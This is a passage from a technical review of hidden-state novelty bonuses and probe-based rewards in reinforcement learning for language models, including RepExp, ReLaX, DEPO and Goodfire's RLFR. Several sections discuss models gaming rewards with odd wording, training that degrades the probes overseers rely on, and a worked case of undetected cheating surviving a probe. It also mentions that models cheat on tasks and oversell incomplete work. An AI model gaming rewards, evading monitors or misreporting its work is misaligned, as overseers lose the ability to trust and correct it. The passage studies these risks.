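Tuyls and colleagues tested RepExp on MATH problems, using five settings for how the 7-billion-parameter Qwen sampled its answers. In four of them, RepExp needed only a third to a sixth as many samples as random choice. It had no advantage in the fifth, a high temperature, which makes improbable words more likely. That setting matters for training. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that the high-temperature answers were often incoherent, so they looked new without being right. A model could also game the bonus by producing such answers.

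The largest gain came in protein design rather than language. Checking a protein design takes laboratory work, so choosing candidates well saves a lot of it. The researchers used ESM3-open, a model that generates protein sequences, to produce 2,048 candidates for each of 214 sequence lengths. They counted a candidate as plausible if ESMFold, a program that predicts protein structures, scored it above 0.8 on two confidence measures. Finding a plausible sequence took 240.3 samples on average with random choice and 6.7 with RepExp. No laboratory tested the sequences. The hidden states came from a separate protein model, so this result concerns learned features in general more than a model's internal representation of its own output.

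The protein and high-temperature results may have the same explanation. Plausible proteins were rare in many of the pools, so they could stand out from the many failures. In high-temperature text, the incoherent answers may stand out instead. An elliptical bonus picks unusual samples, and how often those are correct depends on the rest of the pool.

With selection, the checker looks at only a few answers, but the model still has to write thousands. This makes little sense when the checker is a program that uses little compute. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers therefore applied the bonus while the model was writing. At each step, they raised the probability of words whose hidden states differed from those in its earlier answers. They left the current answer out of the comparison to stop the model from drifting off topic. They tested this on 200 MATH questions that were hardest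 for GPT-4o mini among those it could solve. The method solved fewer questions than ordinary sampling at first, and solved more only after roughly 500 to 640 attempts per question.

### Training with the bonus

For the training experiments, Tuyls and colleagues compared four versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5: the base model without further training, and models trained with plain GRPO, RepExp and Unlikeliness. Unlikeliness rewards correct answers more when the model assigned them a low probability. Like RepExp, it encourages variety, but it doesn't use hidden states. The team ran each training method three times on each task and sampled 256 answers per test question.

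Plain GRPO beat the base model at small k and fell behind at large k, as the sharpening argument predicts. The RepExp models matched or exceeded the base model at large k, with a limited drop in performance at small k. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, RepExp solved as many problems with 80 attempts as GRPO did with 256.

Tuyls and colleagues report the same kind of saving for each task, measured by how few attempts RepExp needed to equal another method's pass@256:

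| Test | Fewer attempts than GRPO | Fewer attempts than Unlikeliness |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5.6 times | 4.1 times |
| GSM8K | 13.4 times | 3.0 times |
| AIME 2024 | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |

These multiples make the differences look larger than they are. At large k, the pass@k curves are nearly flat, so a method that solves slightly more problems can reach another method's final score with far fewer attempts. The GSM8K plot covers only pass rates from about 93% to 99%, so the 13.4-fold saving reflects a gap of a few percentage points at most. RepExp also needs many attempts to be useful. On AIME, it did slightly worse than Unlikeliness until k reached 64. It may therefore help a lot in a training run that keeps looking for rare successes, but it does little for someone who wants one good answer.

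The AIME result is also weaker because the researchers used the same 30 problems for validation and the final test. From each run, they kept the checkpoint with the best pass@1 on those problems. All the trained models had this advantage, so the comparison between them is fairer than the absolute scores, but 30 problems is a small sample.

The comparison with Unlikeliness doesn't isolate the value of hidden states either. The published version of that method includes a strong penalty for moving away from the base model, which helps keep pass@k from falling. Tuyls and colleagues left out this penalty and two other changes so that every method used the same GRPO settings. They also gave Unlikeliness no bonus when all the answers to a problem were right, which is when RepExp's bonus has the most effect. RepExp's lead could come from its use of hidden states, from this difference in when the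 bonus applies, or from both.

Newer work avoids novelty bonuses. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) point out that bonuses add a second objective, which developers must balance carefully against the task reward. They instead train directly for pass@k. An answer's score is its expected improvement over the best of k − 1 others, so a right answer's score is the probability that the others are all wrong. If k is 4, a right answer scores 0.73 on a problem that the model solves 10% of the time and 0.125 on one that it solves half the time. The method then subtracts a baseline to reduce noise in the updates.

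Takashiro and colleagues' method beat plain GRPO, an entropy-based method and an earlier pass@k method. Across five sets of mathematics problems, it improved average pass@256 over the earlier pass@k method by 5.2% with one model and 2.4% with another. It uses only the checker's verdicts, so hidden states aren't necessary for improving results over many attempts. But the verdicts don't distinguish one right answer from another, and the method gets no training signal from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. If hidden states distinguish different ways of solving a problem, they provide information that the verdicts lack. It's unclear how much that information helps, because Takashiro and colleagues didn't compare their method with RepExp.

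### Whether the new answers are really new

The selection experiments can't settle the dispute about sharpening, because every answer in the pool came from the base model. Tuyls and colleagues tested for sharpening more directly. They took one answer to each MATH test question from the base, GRPO and RepExp models and computed each answer's probability under the base model. GRPO's answers were more probable than the base model's own, which is what sharpening means. RepExp's were less probable than the base model's, and this shift was even larger on GSM8K.

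An improbable answer may contain a new method or just unusual wording. The RepExp model still solved most of the problems, so its answers had not simply become incoherent. But the paper doesn't count the distinct methods in the answers, so the shift in probability shows that the text is unusual but not whether the reasoning is.

Pass@256 can't show that a solution was beyond the base model either. If the base model writes a solution once in a thousand attempts, it has only a 23% chance of writing it at least once in 256. A training method that made the solution ten times as common would raise that chance to 92%, and the model would seem to have learned something new. Tuyls and colleagues conclude only that the right kind of exploration may allow a model to escape sharpening. The distinction between new and rare solutions may matter less in practice, because once a solution is common enough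 to appear in groups of eight, GRPO can reinforce it, and the model may go on to find others from there.

### Which model supplies the hidden states

RepExp's features are frozen, although the paper's notation can suggest otherwise because θ appears in the symbol for the hidden states, h_θ, and also denotes the weights of the model in training. The appendix makes clear that the features come from the base model, since it describes the current model's hidden states only as an alternative. The code matches this description. The reward component in verl loads its own copy of Qwen and runs it with gradients switched off.

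Tuyls and colleagues note that taking the hidden states from the current model would make RepExp as fast as plain GRPO. A developer who wanted the speed could switch to these live features and lose the protection that frozen ones give. The paper reports no such training run, so its results don't show whether the gains would survive. Many developers could avoid the overhead and still use frozen features, because they already run the base model to compute a penalty that keeps the trained model close to it. That same pass would supply the frozen hidden states. RepExp's experiments used no such penalty. The features that determine the bonus stayed fixed, but nothing directly kept the trained model's own hidden states, which an overseer would read, near their starting point.

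Tuyls and colleagues measured correctness, the number of answers checked, the probability of the text and the speed of training. They didn't fit a probe to the trained models, examine their features with a sparse autoencoder or test any monitor on them, so their results are no evidence either way on whether RepExp makes a model harder to oversee. Such a test would be fairly simple to add, because GRPO and RepExp started from the same base model and used the same settings. An overseer could fit a probe for dishonesty to the base model and apply it to both trained versions. If the probe lost more accuracy on the RepExp version, that would point to the bonus, since ordinary training would have affected both.

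Such a test would be more necessary if RepExp were used beyond mathematics and code. Tuyls and colleagues suggest future work on tasks without a reliable checker, and ask how to encourage exploration there without also encouraging reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the designers wanted. Their safeguard for all-wrong groups depends on knowing that every answer is wrong, which isn't possible without a reliable checker.

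## Other ways to reward varied hidden states in language models

RepExp compares each answer with the rest of its group, using hidden states from a frozen model. Other researchers have measured variety within a single answer, used the hidden states of the model being trained, or left the weights unchanged and changed only how the model picks words. These choices determine how much pressure training puts on the features that overseers read.

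### Variety within one answer

VERL (velocity-exploiting rank learning), which Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, scores an answer by its effective rank, roughly the number of directions its hidden states use. To compute it, stack the hidden states of the answer's tokens into a table with one row per token. A standard procedure, singular value decomposition, finds the independent directions in the table and gives each a singular value σ, which measures how much of the table lies along it. The usual definition is then

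pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

An answer of 100 tokens with two-dimensional hidden states has an effective rank of 1 if every token has the vector (1, 0), and 2 if half have (1, 0) and half have (0, 1). If 99 have (1, 0) and one has (0, 1), the singular values are 9.95 and 1, and the effective rank is 1.36. The ordinary rank in that case is 2, because it counts any direction used at all.

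VERL recomputes the effective rank as the answer grows. The velocity is the smoothed change in effective rank from one step to the next, and the acceleration is the change in velocity. Without smoothing, an effective rank that goes from 1.0 to 1.5 to 2.5 has velocities of 0.5 and 1.0 and an acceleration of 0.5.

Huang and colleagues treat effective rank as a measure of exploration and velocity as a measure of exploitation, meaning how well the model builds on what it already has. Researchers usually assume that more of one means less of the other. The team found almost no correlation between the two measures and concluded that the trade-off may come from measuring word probabilities instead of hidden states. The result supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because velocity is the rate of change of effective rank, and a quantity and its rate of change are often uncorrelated, as the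 position and speed of a swinging pendulum are. Calling that rate of change "exploitation" is also a choice of definition.

The method adds a term based on effective rank and velocity to each answer's advantage, and uses acceleration to set the balance between the two. The team found that answers with a high effective rank or velocity were sometimes wrong, while acceleration separated right answers from wrong ones more consistently. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families improved at both pass@1 and pass@k, with GRPO and an older algorithm, PPO. The largest gain, which was not typical, was 21.4 percentage points on Gaokao 2024, a set of questions from China's university entrance exam.

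VERL appears to use live features, since it follows the hidden states of the model's own answers through training. The score changes only the advantage, so it can't directly favour one way of encoding a text over another. But the measure isn't fixed, so the same text may score differently once the model has changed. The VERL paper, *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, appeared at a language-technology conference in July 2026. The conference asks whether a paper discusses potential risks. In their *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026), the researchers answered no and added, "This research area does not involve any risks."

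### Training through the hidden states

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ReLaX*, reward variety in how the hidden state moves from one token to the next. They describe the movement with Koopman operator theory, which replaces a complicated rule of motion with a linear one acting on transformed states. ReLaX passes each hidden state xₜ through a small network g, a single layer followed by a squashing function, and finds the matrix K that best predicts each transformed state from the one before:

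g(xₜ₊₁) ≈ K g(xₜ)

Each eigenvalue of K describes one pattern in the movement. The pattern fades from token to token if the eigenvalue's magnitude is below 1, persists if it is 1, and grows if it is above 1. The score, called dynamic spectral dispersion, is the variance of these magnitudes. For two patterns, the score is 0 if both magnitudes are 0.9, and 0.16 if they are 1.0 and 0.2.

The network g learns from the starting model's hidden states and then stays fixed. In ReLaX, it takes as input the hidden states of the model being trained, and the gradient passes through the score into that model's weights. RepExp does the opposite on both points, which are the design choices that matter for oversight. Training with ReLaX can therefore raise the score by changing how the model encodes a text without changing the text. The main experiments track accuracy, answer length, the dispersion score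 and the randomness of the model's word choices, none of which can show whether this happens.

What limits the pressure is the checker. For a group of R answers, ReLaX adds a loss term that falls as the dispersion Dᵢ of good answers rises:

log [ (1/R) Σ exp(−max(Aᵢ, 0) Dᵢ) ]

ReLaX gives a wrong answer zero weight because its advantage is negative. When all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the term has no effect, but RepExp still acts at full strength when every answer is right. In a group of eight, a right answer has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one and 0.38 if it is one of seven, so ReLaX gives the most weight to rare successes.

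Without this weighting, training collapsed and the model ended up worse than before it started. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, a coefficient of 0.1 on the term worked best, 0.3 was only slightly better than plain GRPO, and 1.0 was harmful. The model's word choices became more random as the coefficient rose, but the added variety often didn't improve results.

ReLaX also penalises drift from the starting model, but only for answers whose dispersion passes a threshold. The penalty compares word probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee that an old probe can still read the hidden states.

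With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, ReLaX averaged 50.8 on six sets of mathematics problems and GRPO averaged 40.6. The paper reports 43.5 and 34.8, which are the totals of the six scores divided by seven. Correcting the error widens the gap slightly but doesn't change the ranking of the methods. More than three quarters of the gap comes from two contests, AMC 2022 and AMC 2023. On the harder AIME problems, ReLaX beat GRPO but scored lower than FR3E, a method that encourages exploration through the choice of tokens. ReLaX scored 19.7% on AIME 2024, against 25.2% for FR3E, and 13.8% on AIME 2025, against 14.8%. The GRPO model in this comparison was another team's published model, SimpleRL, so differences in training data or settings may explain part of ReLaX's gain.

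Gains on image problems were smaller. The 7-billion-parameter vision model's score across seven benchmarks rose from 47.9 to 53.2, just above the previous best of 52.5 for a reasoning model of that size. Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that hidden states matter more on these problems because the model processes images internally but answers only in text, so the randomness of its words reveals little about how it used the picture.

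### Steering the sampling instead of the weights

A language model can also explore without any training. *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adapts random network distillation, which rewards a game-playing agent for images that a small network predicts badly. Here the small network, called the distiller, predicts the last layer's hidden state from the first layer's. It starts with random weights and learns while the language model writes. Where its error is low, the language model is probably repeating a kind of computation it has already done.

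The method uses the error to choose the next token. A language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. The model's output layer turns the real last-layer state into logits ℓ and the distiller's prediction into logits ℓ̂. The method then samples from

new logit = ℓ + β(ℓ − ℓ̂)

Suppose two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.0, while the distiller predicted 2.0 and 0.2. With β at 0.5, the new logits are 2.0 and 1.4, and the second token's probability rises from 27% to 35%. The method raises a token's logit if the distiller's prediction was too low and leaves it unchanged if the prediction was correct.

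All the answers the model is writing at the same time share one distiller. Once the distiller has learned a pattern from one answer, the boost for that pattern shrinks in the others, which pushes them toward different approaches. The method slows generation by less than 5%. Zeng and colleagues report that it matched or outperformed other sampling methods in tests on mathematics, science and code, and that reasoning models needed fewer attempts to reach a given pass@k.

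Novelty may not explain all of this. A small network that sees only the first layer can't reproduce everything the later layers compute, so some error will remain even on familiar text. The part of the correction that comes from this error amplifies whatever the deep layers add to the shallow ones, whether or not it is new. Running the method with a distiller that had stopped learning would help separate this effect from that of novelty.

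This method disrupts oversight the least of these methods because the language model's weights never change. A probe fitted to the model still reads the same features. The probe could still make more mistakes if the text became unlike the examples it was trained on, as the probes of Kramár and colleagues did on long prompts. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* lacks this advantage because it applies random network distillation to hidden states during training, when the model's weights also change.

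### Bonuses without an answer checker

All the reward methods described so far rely on a program that marks answers right or wrong. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person instead compares two answers and picks the better one, and training makes answers of that kind more likely. Human judgements are expensive, so it helps to ask about pairs the model will learn something from.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use an elliptical bonus for this. Like RepExp, their method, DEPO, averages last-layer hidden states from a frozen model and projects them to fewer dimensions. It then subtracts one answer's vector from the other's to get a vector ψ for the pair, and compares ψ with past comparisons:

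V = λI + Σ ψₛψₛᵀ

b = γ √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ)

If λ and γ are 1 and people have judged three pairs with ψ = (1, 0), a fourth such pair has a bonus of 0.5, while a pair with ψ = (0, 1) has a bonus of 1. The matrix V keeps growing through training, whereas RepExp starts afresh with each group. In practice, DEPO sets γ by dividing a constant by the typical size of recent values, so the bonus doesn't fade overall, and the history affects only how the bonuses for familiar and unfamiliar comparisons differ.

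By the formula DEPO trains with, the bonus mainly helps unfamiliar answers that the model has become less likely to give, which is close to the researchers' aim of stopping it from ruling out promising answers too early. The bonus b enters this formula as σ(u + b), where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve and u is negative if the model now gives one of the two answers a lower probability than a fixed reference model does. Training pushes that answer's probability up in proportion to the slope of the curve, which is steepest at zero. At u = −2, a bonus of 1 raises the slope from 0.105 to 0.197 and nearly doubles the push. At u = 0, the same bonus lowers the slope from 0.25 to 0.197.

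Zhang, Tang and colleagues report that DEPO consistently beat other exploration methods. They also prove a bound on how much DEPO loses while learning, but the proof assumes that the quality people judge is a linear function of the features. If people care about something the hidden states don't encode linearly, the guarantee no longer applies.

Creative writing has no answer checker either, and there RepExp's bonus did mostly harm. *Rubric Curriculum RL* trains Qwen3-4B to write short stories. A frozen copy of the model compares stories in pairs on one criterion at a time, such as plot or originality, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Training adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The researchers then added RepExp's bonus to see whether it would help:

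| Measure | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing v3, Elo rating | 1577 | 1395 |
| Creative Writing v3, rubric score | 50.1 | 48.6 |
| Creative Writing v3, wins against the original model | 69.3% | 48.9% |
| FictionBench, Elo rating | 1181 | 1070 |
| FictionBench, wins against the original model | 73.9% | 60.0% |
| LechMazur writing score | 80.9 | 82.2 |

Five of the six measures fell when the RepExp bonus was added. On Creative Writing v3, the model trained with the bonus still had a higher Elo rating and rubric score than the model before training, which scored 1000 and 45.4, but it won slightly less than half of its comparisons with that model. The paper nonetheless describes the bonuses as sometimes giving strong gains, especially when RepExp is combined with a second bonus for stories that help the model predict its other stories. With both bonuses, the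 rubric score rose to 50.8 and the LechMazur score to 82.3, but the other four measures were still well below their values for the method without bonuses.

Some of the difference could be chance. Shuffling the order of the criteria should matter little, but it produced Creative Writing win rates from 51.4% to 72.1%, so the fall to 48.9% is only just outside that range. The FictionBench result is less likely to be chance, because the shuffled versions all won at least 73.9% of the time.

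The bonus was also much stronger than in the original RepExp. The researchers rescaled the bonuses in each group to have a standard deviation of 1, then multiplied them by 0.1. If a judge ranks eight stories consistently, their win rates have a standard deviation of about 0.33, so the bonus varies nearly a third as much as the reward for quality. Because of the rescaling, it varies this much even when the stories are almost alike. Without a checker, RepExp's safeguard for all-wrong groups can't apply. The main method also already kept the model's output varied, which left less for a novelty bonus to improve. The result is a reason for caution about using RepExp with these settings on open-ended tasks, but it is weak evidence about RepExp's value in mathematics.

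### Surprise under a fixed earlier model

A simpler bonus does not use hidden states. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, reward a correct answer more when a frozen earlier copy of the model assigns low probability to the reasoning in it. The score is a likelihood computed from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Wrong answers get no bonus, however improbable they are.

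The researchers preferred a frozen copy to the current model so that the target for diversity "does not drift as training progresses". If a model solves most puzzles by method A and a few by method B, a bonus based on the current model rewards B until B becomes common, then starts rewarding A. A bonus based on a frozen copy keeps rewarding B. But the model could then use only B and still collect the bonus, because the bonus measures distance from the model's earlier behavior and doesn't compare the new answers with one another.

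The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, which first learned from another model's worked solutions to logic puzzles and then practised such puzzles with reinforcement learning. Neither stage included mathematics. The team tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 difficult competition problems, with 32 attempts at each:

| Stage | Pass@32 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 16% |
| After learning from worked puzzle solutions | 23% |
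| After reinforcement learning without the bonus | 29% |
| After reinforcement learning with the bonus | 36% |

The last step amounts to seven more problems out of 100. The bonus made only a modest difference when the model had a single attempt, so its main benefit was finding rare solutions. On two other sets of problems, the model with the bonus scored 54.5% and 49.6%, against 48.5% and 46.3% for the model before reinforcement learning. Those comparisons don't isolate the effect of the bonus from that of reinforcement learning itself.

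Maniparambil and colleagues also looked at how the reasoning changed, which the RepExp experiments didn't do. They trained a classifier to label passages as one of nine kinds of step, such as computing, checking or backtracking. Reinforcement learning without the bonus raised the average length of the longest run of routine steps from 3.2 to 6.6. Tentative guesses fell from 2.0 per answer to 0.6, and backtracking fell from 0.41 to 0.08. The bonus brought guessing and backtracking closer to their earlier levels, and both were especially common on problems that only the model with the bonus solved. This is better evidence of a change in problem-solving than unusual wording alone, but labelling the kinds of step doesn't show whether two solutions use different mathematical ideas.

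The fixed copy gives the same protection against gaming as frozen features do, though a model could still pad a correct solution with odd phrases. The method never reads hidden states, so its success raises the question of how much of the benefit of other bonuses depends on them. RepExp and this bonus have not been compared under the same conditions.

### How the methods compare

None of these methods measures novelty over the labelled features of a sparse autoencoder. A bonus for this kind of novelty would let overseers see which features training was rewarding, but it would also put training pressure on the features they use for monitoring.

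| Method | What it scores | Frozen or live | Role of correctness | Reported result | Monitors tested afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepExp | Difference from other answers' hidden states | Frozen | No bonus if all answers are wrong | Matched GRPO's AIME 2024 pass@256 with 80 attempts | None found |
| VERL | Effective rank and its rate of change | Apparently live | Unclear | Up to 21.4 points on Gaokao 2024 | None found |
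| ReLaX | Variety in hidden-state movement | Live, with gradients | Counts only right answers in mixed groups | 50.8 against 40.6 for GRPO on six mathematics sets | None found |
| Latent distilling | Error in predicting deep layers | Language model fixed | None | As good as or better than other sampling methods | None found |
| DEPO | Difference from past comparisons | Frozen | None; people judge the answers | Beat other exploration methods | None found |
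| RepExp in rubric training | Difference from other stories' hidden states | Unclear | None; a model judges the stories | Five of six measures fell | None found |
| Frozen-reference bonus | Likelihood of the text | Frozen | Correct answers only | 36% against 29% on OlymMATH-Hard | None found |

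## The case for using interpretability tools as a training signal

A novelty bonus measures how unusual an answer is, not how good, so most of the methods described so far also rely on a program, a person or another model to judge quality. Some researchers want to get that judgement from hidden states too. They argue that hidden states contain information that is hard to get any other way, and that developers may be able to train on it without losing the ability to oversee the model. Their main working example is RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), which Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire published in February 2026.

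### Teaching a model to correct itself

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem almost instantly, but checking a factual claim, such as whether Grace Kelly's family owned Kylemore Manor, takes a web search. A long answer may contain dozens of such claims. Prasad and colleagues ran a batch of these searches before reinforcement learning. They collected answers from Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to prompts from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the claims with web search, and the team trained probes on Gemma's hidden states to predict Gemini's verdicts. The probes then replaced Gemini during reinforcement learning.

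RLFR uses four probes. Two of them find doubtful claims, and the other two grade the model's attempts to fix them.

| Probe | What it estimates | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Whether a token belongs to the same checkable claim as the token before it | 0.88 |
| Classification | Whether the claim is a hallucination | 0.94 |
| Retraction | Whether the model has properly withdrawn the claim | 0.88 |
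| Correction | Whether the model has replaced the claim with a specific, true one | 0.88 |

When the classification probe's score for a claim passes a threshold, Gemma receives a separate prompt that asks it to maintain, retract or correct the claim. It then writes a short passage doing so. For Kylemore Manor, it wrote that no such estate existed and that Kelly had instead trained at the American Academy of Dramatic Arts. The retraction or correction probe grades the passage, and the reward is a product:

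reward = readability × relevance × probe score

The untrained Gemma scores the passage's readability and relevance from its text. These scores are multiplied by the probe's score, so gibberish that happens to score well on the probe gets no reward if its readability is zero.

The reward could also lead the model to retract everything, because a good retraction only has to identify the error and admit uncertainty, while a good correction also needs a true replacement. The team therefore added a penalty that keeps the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40, and adjusted the penalty's weight during training.

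Prasad and colleagues estimate that grading the first 300 of 360 training steps would have cost about $344,064 with Gemini, while the probes cost about $3,818, or 90 times less. But their announcement on Goodfire's website gives a cost of roughly $2,500 for the whole run, so the exact saving is uncertain. The comparison covers only the grading during training, not the searches that produced the probes' training data.

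### Where the 58% comes from

On 999 held-out test prompts, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. Ten percentage points of that reduction came from training, after which the model hallucinated less even with no probes running. Another 35 came from inserting each fix into the answer while the model was still writing it. If the model has just retracted a mention of Kylemore Manor in a biography, it is less likely to go on to describe the house, and seeing the correction may also make it more careful in general. The remaining 12.5 points are the net effect of fixing individual errors.

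More than four fifths of the reduction therefore depends on running the probes whenever someone uses the model. The probes find doubtful claims and help choose among 32 candidate fixes for each one. Without them, the trained model achieves only the 10% reduction.

The original Gemma, which had no RLFR training, also hallucinated about 31% less when the same probes monitored it and its own fixes were inserted into its answers. Training on the probes' scores accounts for most of the other 27 points, and choosing among 32 fixes accounts for a small part. The effect of training is substantial, but about half of the headline figure is evidence for using probes as monitors, which few people dispute.

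The system also left many errors in place. Its probes detected 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and failed to resolve the other 42%.

The model reduced its errors while saying about as much as before. Without inserted fixes, it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Gemini rated the trained model's answers above the original's in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons. Most scores on standard tests barely changed, though the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

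The hallucination figures have a weakness that is harder to rule out, because Gemini both labelled the training data for the probes and graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools. If Gemini consistently mistakes some kind of true claim for a false one, the probes will learn the mistake, the model will learn to avoid such claims, and Gemini will count this as a reduction in hallucinations. The team checked many of the labels by hand to guard against this.

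### Information the model has but does not state

The best argument for reading hidden states comes from an experiment without any training. The original Gemma wrote 256 candidate fixes for each hallucination. The team then picked among them using either the probes' scores or Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. The fixes chosen with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often.

Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma's hidden states contain a good ranking of the fixes that Gemma can't express in words. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on Gemini's verdicts and Gemma as a judge was not. Training Gemma on the same labels to write out verdicts would show how much of the gap comes from the hidden states.

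Goodfire's researchers offer several possible reasons why the model doesn't use the information, if it is there. The model may not reliably identify whether the user wants facts or fiction, or earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers. The part of the network that checks facts may also have little influence on the part that chooses words.

RLFR works because its scores estimate the probability that a fix is good. The team checked that the probes were well calibrated, so about 80% of the passages scored around 0.8 really were good fixes. An elliptical bonus doesn't estimate a probability, so RLFR's success is no evidence that unusual hidden states are worth rewarding. It does support computing a score from frozen features and adding it to the reward as a plain number, which RepExp also does. In RLFR, this changed the intended behaviour, as measured by a grader that didn't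 use hidden states.

### Not fighting gradient descent

RLFR's reward comes from probes that run on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so that the model being trained can't fool them by changing its own hidden states. Prasad and colleagues report that the probes worked about as well on the trained model's hidden states, though they acknowledge that more training could change this.

The frozen copy is one application of a broader programme that Goodfire calls intentional design. Thomas McGrath, the company's chief scientist, described it in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* in February 2026. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. McGrath wants them to see what the model is learning from each example and correct it during training, which he compares to closed-loop control in engineering.

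McGrath's example is a text that solves an arithmetic problem in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts talking like a pirate. A sparse autoencoder can separate the two lessons. For each feature j, it gives a direction dⱼ in the hidden states and a strength aⱼₜ at each token t. If gₜ is the gradient at that token's hidden state, the feature's share of the update is

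sⱼ = (1/T) Σₜ aⱼₜ (dⱼ · gₜ)

where T is the number of tokens. Features with large values of sⱼ are the ones this text would change most. In the example, they include features for arithmetic and pirate talk, but also ones for encouraging language and for sentences that begin with "So".

The obvious next step is to delete the pirate part of the gradient:

g′ = g − (g · d) d

Here d is the pirate direction, scaled to length 1. If g is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), then g′ is (0, 4), and the update no longer pushes the hidden state along d. According to McGrath, this eventually fails because training on the texts still rewards pirate talk, so the model learns to represent it along another direction. His principle is not to fight gradient descent, which means avoiding methods that oppose what the model learns from the data. He writes that other algorithms can keep the arithmetic and drop the pirate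 talk, but the essay doesn't describe one in enough detail to test.

Neel Nanda makes the principle more precise in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Training tends to take the easiest route to a higher score. An intervention therefore has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way to do well, but if there is also an acceptable way to do well, defeating the intervention only has to be harder than learning the acceptable way. In RLFR, the model has an acceptable way to earn a high reward, which is to write an honest retraction.

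A novelty bonus can conflict with the rest of training. GRPO tends to concentrate a model on its most common correct solution, while the bonus rewards the others. A model can satisfy both by learning a second method, or by keeping the first and varying the wording. Nanda's reasoning suggests that it will do whichever is easier. Learning a new method could be easier if the problem has several well-known solutions, but if the model knows only one, changing the wording is probably easier.

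McGrath's calculation could show which labelled features the updates from a novelty bonus affect, including any that overseers use as warning signs. This would use interpretability tools to inspect the training without making them part of the reward.

### What an accurate probe selects

Another argument applies even without a frozen copy. In *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), the blogger williawa points out that reinforcement learning selects among answers the model already gives. If a probe for cheating is accurate, most of the answers it doesn't flag are honest, so training will mainly reinforce honesty.

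Suppose a model cheats on half of its coding tasks, and a probe catches 95% of the cheating with no false alarms. Of 1,000 answers, 500 are honest, 475 are cheating that the probe flags, and 25 are cheating that it misses. If training eliminates the flagged answers and leaves the others in the same proportions, the model then cheats in 25 cases out of 525, or 4.8%.

Cheating has fallen by about 90%, but the probe misses all the cheating that remains. An overseer with only that probe would conclude that the model never cheats. The calculation also assumes that honest answers and undetected cheating earn the same reward. If undetected cheating passes more of the program's tests than honest answers do, its share will grow. Williawa accepts that the argument probably fails for a superintelligent model that tries to defeat the probe.

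The same post argues that letting the gradient pass through the probe is much riskier. Cheating may involve many parts of the network, but a linear probe reads only one direction, so it is easier to shift the hidden states slightly relative to that direction than to change the behaviour.

For a novelty bonus, the corresponding question is how often an unusual answer contains a new method. If 30 of 100 high-scoring correct answers contain one and the other 70 are only oddly worded, selection will mostly reinforce odd wording. The RepExp experiments didn't measure this share, but it probably varies a good deal, since RepExp lost its advantage over random choice when the model sampled at a high temperature. Williawa's argument therefore supports novelty bonuses only where someone has shown that unusual hidden states usually indicate different reasoning.

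### Every training signal is a proxy

Nanda argues more broadly that all training relies on proxies, measurable stand-ins for what developers want. By convention, developers may train on a model's behaviour but should not train on its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), and few have tried training on its hidden states. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid it on hidden states. He thinks researchers haven't yet established the facts that determine which proxies are safe to train on.

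*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a blog post that develops this argument, points out that developers already train on many proxies. In the original version of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training a model on written principles, a reward model scored answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It learned partly from another language model's judgements about which answers were less harmful. The post takes it as a sign that training on proxies has worked so far that current models behave fairly well, though it acknowledges that they still cheat on tasks and oversell incomplete work.

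When a reader predicted that models would quickly learn to evade a probe, Nanda replied that a reward model is already close to being a probe. It is typically a language model with a linear readout on its last layer, so its score has the same form as a linear probe's, w · h + b. Developers have already trained models with reward models, and Nanda infers that this did not do anything very bad to interpretability. But the comparison mainly supports using frozen features, because a reward model is usually a separate network that stays fixed during training, so the model being trained can't change the hidden states behind its score.

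Nanda also argues that some goals are easier to specify from a model's internals than from its outputs. Developers would like to know whether a model behaved well for the right reasons or only because it recognised a test. A sincere model and one that is pretending may write exactly the same text. A reward based on that text couldn't favour one over the other, but hidden states might distinguish them.

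The most ambitious reason for training on internals is to reward a model's motives, but features read from a frozen copy can't do this. If a sincere and an insincere model write the same words in reply to the same prompt, the frozen copy gives both the same reward. To reward a motive that doesn't show in the text, developers would have to read the hidden states of the model in training, and so lose the protection of the frozen copy that made RLFR attractive. RLFR avoids this problem because a claim's truth doesn't depend on why the model made it.

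Novelty bonuses are in a similar position to RLFR. Developers want new methods, but comparing the wording of two answers is a poor way to find them because the same method can be worded in many ways. A new method normally shows in the text, though, so a frozen copy of the model can register it. The argument that internals can specify what text-based measures miss therefore applies fairly well, as long as the hidden states represent the method more strongly than the style.

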